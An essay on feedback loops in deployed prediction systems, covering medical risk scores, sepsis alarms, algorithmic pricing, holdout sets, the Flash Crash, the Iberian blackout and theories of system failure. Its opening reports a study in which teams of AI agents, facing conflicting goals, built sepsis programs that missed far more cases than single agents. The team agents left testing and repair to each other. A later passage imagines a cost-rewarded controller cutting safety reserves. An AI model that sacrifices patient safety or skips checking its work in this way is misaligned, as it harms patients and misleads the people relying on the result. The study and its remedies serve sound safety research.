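The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases, the minimum for 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

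The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

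Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. In the sepsis task, each team member was assigned one module, and no one was assigned the whole program. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they noticed. Accounting for whether each run included testing, discovery and an attempted repair removed 84% of the average gap.

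That figure may be too high. Another language model read the transcripts to judge whether these behaviours had occurred, and it had already been given the number of sepsis cases the program missed. It had to support each judgement with a quotation, but that number could still have influenced what it looked for. The explanation also fits the news recommender less well, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

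Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent with every model. On the recommender task, Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind.

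## Records of deployed systems and ways to measure the loop

A complete record of a data feedback loop would show a prediction, an action someone took because of it, the changed outcome, and a later model trained on that outcome. Researchers can arrange to observe all four in an experiment, but in working hospitals and markets they usually observe one or two and infer the rest.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

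The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as unlikely to die came from a large project in the 1990s (Cooper and colleagues, 1997). The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a program that learned simple rules from the data revealed the asthma pattern. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care and died less often than other patients.

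A neural network was the most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The team still decided not to try the neural network on patients, because it had presumably learned the asthma rule too and nobody could inspect it for similar mistakes, for instance about pregnant women. Logistic regression had also learned the rule, but the team could correct the model by changing one number.

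Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more readable model on data from 14,199 of these patients. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk by Caruana, mentions the speed of treatment as well as its intensity, so intensive care may explain only part of the asthma effect.

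The records contain the lower death rate but not its cause, which is a convincing inference. The rest of the loop never happened, because no model had influenced the patients' care. If hospitals had acted on the prediction and sent asthmatics home, retraining would probably have corrected the error, but only after some of these patients had died.

### Scotland's admission score

Scotland has come closer to a full loop. Every month, its public health agency calculates almost every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors can look up this score, called SPARRA, and offer extra care to people at high risk. The agency used the third version for about ten years without retraining it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, built from records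 of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the third version's scores.

If doctors saw patients more often because the third version gave them high scores, the fourth version may have learned to underestimate those patients' risk, like the retrained sepsis alarm. If it simply replaced the third, doctors might stop the extra appointments that had kept the risk down.

The timing of the data is documented, but not the effect on admissions. Liley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe how the health system would behave without the score, because doctors across Scotland have access to it. They also don't report how often doctors acted on it.

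Two of their results don't settle the question, though they may look reassuring. The fourth version had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the third, and the 50,000 people it rated highest included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the third version's top 50,000 did. But if doctors had prevented admissions among people with high third-version scores, this comparison would count those prevented admissions as the third version's errors. In another test, a model trained on data up to 2014 was still as accurate in 2017. Doctors could see the third version's scores throughout those years, so a constant effect of the scores on admissions would not have shown up as a decline in accuracy.

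Liley and colleagues propose giving doctors the higher of the two scores. Someone rated 30% by the third version and 18% by the fourth would keep the 30%. This slightly reduces accuracy, but it prevents the new version from lowering a score just because acting on the old one reduced the person's risk. It also keeps scores high for people whose risk has fallen for other reasons. If the agency did the same at every update, no new version could lower anyone's score.

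### Sepsis alarms that follow the doctor

A sepsis alarm can seem to predict the illness when it is detecting that a doctor already suspects it. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was built into a large supplier's hospital record software, used antibiotic orders as an input, so ordering antibiotics could raise a patient's score. The company had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined outside tests covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, but this gap alone does not show how much the antibiotic orders had helped the model.

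A more direct check is to count only predictions made before doctors acted, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) did for one sepsis model. Excluding predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics lowered the AUC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others. Under one of those two, counting only predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, a blood test often used when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC to 0.75. The same restriction raised a second measure of accuracy, which depends more on how many alarms are correct. The model's predictions evidently reflected more than doctors' treatment decisions, though doctors' earlier suspicions may have improved them.

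How predictions are counted can matter even more. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), the second version of the Epic model had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 per hospital stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same version on 31,951 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.86 when using each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when counting every prediction. A hospital that changed its counting method between two checks could easily mistake the resulting change in AUC for a feedback effect.

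### Petrol prices and car charging

Researchers can observe more of the loop in markets, where prices are often public. German petrol stations must report every price change to the government. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) used these reports to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce adopting it, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and by how much a station changed its price, and in how quickly it reacted to rivals.

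Average margins rose by about 9% after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both had apparently adopted the software and did not change if only one had. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. The economists observed the prices but inferred the adoption dates and the learning. Software that matches every price cut within minutes could also make undercutting pointless without learning anything.

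Hirth lists six field studies of electric cars whose owners or operators respond to prices. All but the one in Utrecht found new peaks:

| Place | Evidence | Price signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Randomised trial with 600 households | Charge for using more than 5 kW between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. | New peaks after 2 a.m. in groups of ten households |
| Alberta, Canada | Randomised trial with 202 car owners | Reward for charging at off-peak times | More than twice as many overloads |
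| Denmark | Meter readings from a residential substation and industrial sites | Hourly market price plus a network charge | 76% of overloads in the cheap night hours |
| Flanders, Belgium | Meter readings from 42,089 homes | Day and night tariff | Winter peaks between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. where cars charged fast |
| United Kingdom | Charging data from 96 households | Cheap rate from 11:30 p.m. | New peak around 1 a.m. once 20% of homes had a car |
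| Utrecht, Netherlands | Experiment with public chargers in five local grids | Market price plus a charge that depended on local load | Overloaded time down from 1.6% to 1.3% |

The two randomised trials give the best evidence that a price signal made owners change when they charged. In Flanders, the researchers attribute the late peak to the night tariff, but the meter readings can't prove it. Some of the peaks are partly calculated rather than measured. In Alberta, the overloads occurred on hypothetical transformers that each served ten of the cars, and the British researchers fed real charging data into simulated networks. In Utrecht, the operator limited charging at the cheapest rates to prevent a delayed peak.

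These studies show how prices affect charging but very little about how charging affects prices, because too few cars took part to move the wholesale market.

### Holdout sets and how to size them

None of the hospital records above includes a random group of patients treated without the model, which a holdout set provides. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, explain the method using pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. A risk score based on an early scan helps doctors decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it.

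Shortly before each update, the hospital would randomly choose some women as a holdout set and not calculate their scores. Their doctors would follow best practice for treating patients without a score. The hospital would then train the new version only on the holdout set's outcomes and use it for later patients. Women who received a score but no aspirin can't replace the holdout set, because their doctors had reasons for not prescribing it.

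The aim is to estimate what the risk would be without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors adjust the treatment to the score, repeated retraining could settle on a predicted risk of 30%. That prediction would be accurate, but the patient would get milder treatment than someone with a 50% untreated risk should.

A larger holdout set makes the new score more accurate but leaves more people without one. If *n* of *N* patients are held out, the total harm is *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*), where *k*₁ is the average harm to a patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the average harm to a patient with a score trained on the *n* held-out patients.

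Suppose 5% of 100,000 patients would have a bad outcome without a score. A perfect score would reduce this rate to 4%, and a score trained on *n* patients would result in a rate of (4 + 1,000/*n*)%.

| Patients held out | Bad outcomes among them | Bad outcomes among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 3,990 | 4,240 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3,690 | 4,190 |
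| 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,240 | 4,240 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,010 | 4,510 |

The best size for the holdout set is about 10,000 patients. With four times as many patients in the population, it would only double, to 20,000, so large health systems can hold out a smaller share. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the extra harm grows more slowly than the population if the hospital uses holdout sets and updates the score more often as the population grows. Without holdout sets, the extra harm grows at least in proportion to the population, whether the hospital retrains the score on all its records or never updates it.

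The formula requires knowing *k*₂(*n*), the harm that would result from scores nobody has built yet. A hospital could measure it by giving some patients weaker scores, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this expensive and ethically doubtful, and suggest expert opinion as an alternative. The method also assumes that doctors treat held-out patients as if the score had never existed, but doctors who have used it for years may have learned which patients it flags.

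The main objection is that the hospital withholds a useful score from some patients. In the example, the 10,000 held-out patients have 500 bad outcomes instead of the 410 they would have had with the new score. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that once a tool is part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get.

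Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to use a holdout set, because without one everyone ends up with an inaccurate score. In the example, this is true only if the old score has become so inaccurate that more than 4.19% of patients have a bad outcome. A hospital would need some evidence of such a decline before asking patients to go without a score. The reply is most persuasive for conditions such as tooth decay, where going without a score does little harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that some hospitals may find it unacceptable to leave even one patient without a score, and that those hospitals will have to use a worse one.

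### Trials that randomise whole wards

A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole wards, clinics or doctors, rather than individual patients, to work with or without a model. This prevents a doctor from applying what the model taught them about one patient to another patient in the group without it. Comparing outcomes between the two groups shows whether the model helps patients. The group without the model also provides data that the model has not influenced, which can be used for the next version.

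The trial assumes that the wards don't affect one another, for example through doctors who work in both groups. It also needs many patients, because those in the same ward share staff and routines. If outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.02, 2,000 patients in 40 wards of equal size provide about as much information as 1,000 independent patients.

Experiments in markets have to randomise larger clusters. If researchers gave pricing software to a random half of the petrol stations in one town, prices at the other half would change too, so the researchers would have to randomise whole towns instead. For electric cars that respond to the wholesale electricity price, even a town is too small a cluster, because everyone in the country faces the same price.

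Caruana and colleagues write that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care just to collect better data. This objection is strong when doctors know a treatment works, as with intensive care for asthmatics with pneumonia, but much weaker for a new model, because nobody yet knows whether following its advice helps. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the hospital would have harmed fewer patients if it had first tried its model on half its wards. Hospitals can also introduce a model ward by ward in random order, so that every ward eventually gets it, although researchers must then separate the model's effect from other changes over time.

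### Adding back the prevented cases

Ansari and colleagues propose a way to measure an alarm's accuracy without withholding it from anyone. Their method estimates how many bad outcomes the alarm prevented and adds them back to the records.

Suppose a hospital treated 100 of every 1,000 patients before it introduced an alarm and treats 200 now. Other evidence indicates that treatment lowers a treated patient's risk of a crisis by 30 percentage points. The 100 additional treatments therefore prevented about 30 crises. In general, treatment lowers the overall crisis rate by its effect on treated patients multiplied by the share of patients treated, and the alarm's effect is the change in that product since the alarm was introduced.

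The alarm sounds for 200 patients. Of these, 40 have a crisis anyway, and another 30 would have had one if it had not been prevented. The alarm stays silent for 800 patients, of whom 30 have a crisis. From the raw records, only 20% of alarms seem correct (40 of 200), and the alarm seems to catch 57% of crises (40 of 70). Counting the prevented crises, 35% of alarms were correct (70 of 200), and the alarm caught 70% of crises (70 of 100).

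All 30 go to the group with an alarm because the method assumes that the model affects care only through alarms. That assumption is false if staff also read the scores of patients who never set off an alarm. The method also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, which excludes sepsis alarms that keep updating their scores.

The hardest step is estimating the 30 percentage points. Unless a trial provides the figure, researchers have to estimate it from ordinary records. This requires the same data as prediction under intervention, and no test can confirm that those data are complete. A hospital that overestimates the effect of its treatment will also overestimate the accuracy of its alarm. If treatment lowers the risk by only 10 points, for example, the alarm prevented 10 crises and 25% of its alarms were correct, not 35%.

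Ansari and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations, where the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. When treatment became 16 percentage points more common, the uncorrected figures understated the share of crises caught by about 40% and the share of alarms that were correct by about 65%. Every patient keeps the alarm, so the method avoids the ethical objection to holdout sets. But if its assumptions are wrong, a hospital may keep using a bad model for everyone.

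### A test for drift that the model causes

The usual statistical tests for drift detect that data have changed, but not why. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a test that deliberately varies the predictions, much as engineers vary a controller's actions to learn about the system. Suppose a video site wants to know whether its recommendations change who visits:

1. The site divides visitors into age bands and recommends sport to some bands and music to others in a fixed pattern, regardless of what its model predicts.
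2. After a set number of visitors, such as 1,000, it swaps the two recommendations, and it keeps swapping them at the same interval.
3. For each interval, it compares the first 100 visitors with the last 100 to see which groups have grown.
4. A statistical test checks whether groups grew more when they got the right recommendation than when they got the wrong one.

A school holiday might bring in more teenagers, but their numbers would not rise and fall with the swaps. The test assumes that outside changes don't follow the same schedule as the swaps, and that visitors react before the next swap.

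In simulations with 100,000 cases each, longer intervals made the test better at detecting the model's influence. The test also worked well on real loan and drinking water data with artificial drift added, but it failed on credit card data in which 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. When the model had no influence, the test falsely detected influence in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings. The researchers consider this promising, but the false positive rate is far above the 1% significance level they chose.

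A standard test for rising error did not detect the loop in any of these simulations, because the loop did not make the model less accurate. The new test can also miss a loop if most cases still go to a model that has already reached a stable point. The model's influence continues, but the data no longer change, so there is little drift to detect. The best time to run the new test is therefore soon after deployment.

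The method requires the site to deliberately make some wrong predictions. This is tolerable for videos but would be hard to defend in a hospital. The researchers accept that another method is needed where deliberate errors are unethical. Using the pattern for only a fraction of cases would reduce the harm but also make the test less sensitive.

### Using logged predictions as inputs

System owners who have stored every prediction can try to learn from past records how predictions affect outcomes. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang train a second model that predicts the outcome from a person's characteristics and the prediction that person received. Before deploying a new model, a lender could enter its predictions into this second model to estimate how many borrowers would default.

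This usually fails if the old model always gave the same prediction to people with the same characteristics. If the lender's model used only income, an analyst can't use the records to separate the effect of a low income from the effect of the higher interest rate that followed the prediction. In a simulation of such a case based on US census data, including the logged predictions made the forecasts worse.

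As with controllers, small random changes solve the problem. But for a lender, this would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say current regulation does not allow.

Two other methods require no randomness. One can be used when the old model's predictions follow a more complicated curve than the direct link between income and default. The extra bends can reveal how the predictions affect defaults, but only if the owners are right that the direct link is simpler. The other method compares cases just above and below a cut-off. Suppose a sepsis alarm sounds above a score of 30%, and 30% of patients just below the cut-off have a crisis, compared with 12% of those just above it. The two groups are almost alike except for the alarm, so the alarm probably caused most of the difference. This comparison doesn't require turning off the alarm for anyone,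 but it applies only to patients near the cut-off unless the owners make further assumptions.

Scotland's records might allow a similar analysis. The third version of SPARRA divides most of its inputs into ranges, so two people who differ only slightly can have noticeably different scores. If the person with the higher score is admitted less often than expected, doctors may have acted on that score.

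The method assumes that predictions change outcomes but not who appears in the data. It also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else, which is false for traders and electric cars that respond to the same market.

### Why complete records are rare

All these methods need information that organisations seldom keep, especially about the actions people take because of a prediction. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that hospitals may not record an intervention. Even when they do, the record rarely shows whether the prediction prompted it. A doctor who prescribes aspirin to a woman with a high risk score might have done so without seeing the score. The predictions are often missing too, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found few public datasets that include them.

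Retraining is also infrequent. Scotland updated its score once in about ten years, so a record covering five retrainings at that pace would take about 50 years. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports that healthcare still relies mainly on models that don't update themselves, and that licences can prevent hospitals from retraining the models they buy. Most studies of declining accuracy use research databases instead of data from models in live use.

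Davis and colleagues examined two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. One predicts suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one case. In February 2021 this number rose to about 136 because the hospital had just extended the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, it was still about 22.

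The other model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. In the last year of the study, fewer seemed to return than the model predicted. It was impossible to tell from the data whether care had improved or the model had become less accurate. Some patients may also have gone to other hospitals, which the records would not show.

To record a whole loop, a hospital would have to store every score along with the model version that produced it, whether anyone opened it, and the treatment and outcome that followed. It would also help to ask doctors what they plan to do before they see the score, to learn which decisions the score changed.

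## Accident investigations and theories of system failure

After a large enough accident, investigators can demand records that researchers seldom get. They have reconstructed the 2010 crash in US stock prices and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal almost second by second. Learning systems play no part in the official account of either event. The program that sold into the falling market and the devices that disconnected Spain's power plants followed fixed rules. The two cases therefore show how quickly a reinforcing loop can run through a real market or grid when many controllers react to a signal that their own reactions change, but they can't show how retraining goes wrong.

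### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, with US share prices already falling, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to the official account by the staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a program sold contracts from 2:32 p.m. at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

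Trading volume is usually a fair sign of how much a market can absorb, but it was misleading that afternoon because high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the official report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program counted these resales as volume and sold faster. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, calls this the "hot potato" effect and argues that it probably increased the sale's temporary effect on the price.

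Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands several times within the next minute before it reaches someone who keeps it.

| Times each contract changes hands | Total volume per minute settles at | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 990 |
| 5 | 18,200 | 1,640 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keep growing |

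If each contract sold creates more than 1/0.09, or about 11, contracts of trading volume, the program sells more than one contract in the next minute for each one it sold. Nobody designed this loop, which depends on both the program's rule and how often other firms resell. It is a hidden loop of the kind Sculley and colleagues described.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At the earlier volume, the same rule would have sold about 340 contracts a minute and taken an hour and three quarters to sell all 35,000. This comparison is rough because much of the extra volume came from other people's selling.

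By 2:45:28 the price of the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computer then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal, according to a report by the futures industry association FIA.

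The pause did not protect individual shares. Their falling prices triggered customers' standing orders to sell if a share fell below a set price, and few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

### The dispute over the cause

In a survey that June, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues checked this using records showing which account made each trade, and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders bought at first, which slowed the fall, and then sold what they had bought. Kyle adds that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented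 the crash.

Fast traders made the crash worse partly through a practice that usually does little harm. When only a few buy orders remain at the best price, fast traders sell to those last buyers before anyone slower can, and the price drops to the next level a few milliseconds sooner. In a falling market, this speeds up the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues suspect that it also makes ordinary market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, hold fewer contracts, which leaves the market less able to absorb the next large sale. They couldn't measure this effect because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

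The seller, a Kansas company called Waddell & Reed, argued that its trades made up about 1% of the day's volume and did not move the price, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. The percentage may well be right, but it is a poor defence because most of that afternoon's volume was contracts that were soon for sale again, whereas the company was selling without buying back. However, earlier price falls had already used up many of the buy orders, so the same sale on a calmer day might have caused little trouble.

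US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish that those orders set off the crash.

The official report and the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues largely agree, but they are not independent, because the regulators based part of their account of the trigger on an early version of the paper. The amplifying loop seems well established, since it follows from the program's rule and the recorded trades. It is much less certain how far prices would have fallen without the sale.

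The pause's effect is also uncertain, since nobody can know whether prices would have turned without it. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses followed by an auction, so that buyers return together instead of each waiting for a lower price. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). A pause helps when buyers are briefly missing, but it can't restore a price that has fallen for a good reason.

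### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was the first European blackout caused by voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from countries the blackout had not affected. The panel's conclusions are in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

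A high-voltage line that carries little power raises the voltage. Power plants and large coils called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work.

That morning, the flow of power across the grid had begun to oscillate. Spanish and French operators stopped the oscillations with measures they had agreed in advance, but these reduced the power carried by lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also switched off shunt reactors because the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Staff switched the reactors by hand and ran out of time to connect the rest.

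| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Plants producing 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

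Power plants disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment. But a disconnected plant no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises for the remaining plants, and some of them reach their own limits. This loop has the same structure as the one among the five funds with risk limits, except that the voltage rises instead of the price falling. The three groups of plants in the table supplied about 2,000 megawatts, only 8% of what Spain was using, and the whole sequence took 24 seconds.

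Small solar installations on homes also switched off. Towns then drew more power from the transmission grid, which reduced the load on some of its lines and raised the voltage again.

An automatic defence plan cut off customers, the standard response when a grid has too little power. ENTSO-E reports that this could not stop the blackout because the problem was excess voltage. Cutting off customers may have raised the voltage further, because it also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

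The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on lines where Portugal allowed 420, which left little room before plants disconnected. Solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when they cut output rapidly, their absorption fell just as rapidly. Conventional plants had to follow a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but the rules didn't specify how fast they had to react, and plants that missed the target lost no money. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid.

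Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout renewed a political argument over Spain's dependence on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The findings don't fully support either side. Solar and wind plants failed to steady the voltage, but so did some conventional plants, and the panel considers the remedies already technically feasible.

The panel did not assign liability. Its members included an employee of Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, which denied wrongdoing after the report appeared (PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*).

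### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) identifies two properties that together make serious accidents inevitable in the long run: tight coupling and interactive complexity. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't see at the time. In a nuclear plant, for example, a leaking valve can disturb an instrument with an unrelated function. An assembly line is not complex in this sense, because a fault at one station affects the next in an obvious way.

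Perrow argues that unexpected interactions and tight coupling are so dangerous together because they require conflicting responses. Staff on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling leaves no time for improvising and requires rehearsed responses under central command. An organisation can't easily do both. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

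The Spanish grid fits this description well. Operators raised the voltage by damping the oscillations, and the defence plan was useless because it was built for a different kind of failure. In the Flash Crash, a selling rule interacted with other firms' resales. The trading pause works as a small test of the theory, because it loosened the coupling for five seconds without changing any of the programs, and prices stopped falling.

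The most common objection is that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that the theory is too vague to test and covers only a small share of real accidents. Perrow's own chart, for example, placed power grids with dams, among systems that are tightly coupled but not especially complex. Grids may have become more complex since then, as many small producers have joined them, but if supporters reclassify grids only after a failure, the theory did not predict that failure.

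Coupling is easier to measure than complexity because engineers can compare how long a disturbance takes to spread with how long people need to respond. On 28 April the disturbance spread in 24 seconds, less time than it took to connect a reactor by hand. Complexity has no such measure, and an investigator who already knows the outcome will find surprising interactions in almost any accident.

### Organisations that rarely fail

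In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other Berkeley researchers began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. On US aircraft carriers, young crews land jets on a moving deck, often at night, with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers found that carriers solve Perrow's dilemma by switching between two ways of working. Orders normally come from above, but when the pace rises, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

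Later writers summarised this research as a handful of traits of "high-reliability organisations". NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from a US energy laboratory, applies several of these traits to running a power grid. They include reluctance to simplify, deference to expertise and close attention to the system's current performance.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear forces. Their safety record looked excellent because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. But Sagan found many close calls. Safety devices had helped cause some of them, and some officers had reasons not to report them. A clean record may therefore reflect luck as well as skill.

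Nancy Leveson, who developed STAMP, and her colleagues raised a different objection in 2009. They argued that some of the favourite examples of high reliability are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers keep aircraft far apart, so other pilots have time to react when one makes a mistake. If so, these organisations don't refute Perrow, because they follow his advice to loosen the coupling.

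The dispute is hard to settle because the two claims hardly conflict. Perrow held that accidents in certain systems are inevitable but may be very rare, which is consistent with decades without a disaster. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much good management can achieve without redesigning the system. In Spain, more attentive staff might have noticed earlier that too few reactors were connected, but no staff could have acted in time once the plants began to disconnect.

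### Drift towards the boundary

Perrow's theory describes a system at one moment, whereas the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen wanted to explain how a system becomes unsafe over time. In a 1997 paper, he pictured people at work as moving within three boundaries, which mark where the organisation goes bankrupt, where the workload becomes unbearable and where the work stops being safe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary, and nobody knows exactly where it lies.

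Backup protection makes the boundary even harder to see. If a system has several layers of defence, someone can neglect one for years without any visible effect, because the others still work.

Suppose the monthly chance of a blackout is 0.01% when an operator keeps ten units of reserve, and it doubles with every unit removed. The operator removes one unit after each quiet month to save money. There is a 90% chance that ten months pass without a blackout, in which case each month's records support another cut. By then no reserve is left and the monthly risk is about 10%, roughly a thousand times what it was at the start.

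A learning controller rewarded for saving money could make the same series of cuts without pressure from managers. Its data would include the savings but not the accident. Analysts face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a crash from records of a calm market, but here the controller itself is using up the safety margin.

The Spanish case is consistent with drift. Plants that failed to absorb enough reactive power paid no penalty, and high voltage limits left a narrow margin. But drift happens over years, and ENTSO-E's findings mostly concern the state of the grid on one day. To test for drift, investigators would need to establish whether margins had been shrinking and why. They would also need to look at grids that did not fail, because savings and shortcuts are easy to find in any organisation after an accident.

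### Bainbridge's ironies

Drift also affects people's skills. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers replace operators because they consider them unreliable, but still leave operators the tasks that no one knew how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators who rarely run the plant by hand lose the skill to do so, yet they usually have to take over in abnormal conditions, which demand more skill than usual.

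Bainbridge noticed that a good automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. The readings look normal until the controller reaches its limit, and the operator then takes over a system that has been failing for some time. If designers use a computer because it decides faster or better than people can, asking a person to check its decisions as they happen makes little sense.

The two accidents support this last point more than the others. No trader could have counted resales within 14 seconds and corrected the selling program. The exchange's pause worked because it was automatic. In Spain, though, the weak point was a manual step, and the panel did not list loss of skill through automation among the causes. Faster automatic control of the voltage might have prevented the blackout, so it does not support reading Bainbridge only as a warning that automation is dangerous.

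### AI in the control room

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, published a paper in 2024 on AI in real-time system operations. The paper treats AI as an aid to human operators, who remain responsible for what happens on the grid. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, similarly describes machine learning as a source of "real-time insights and recommendations" that help operators decide faster at critical moments.

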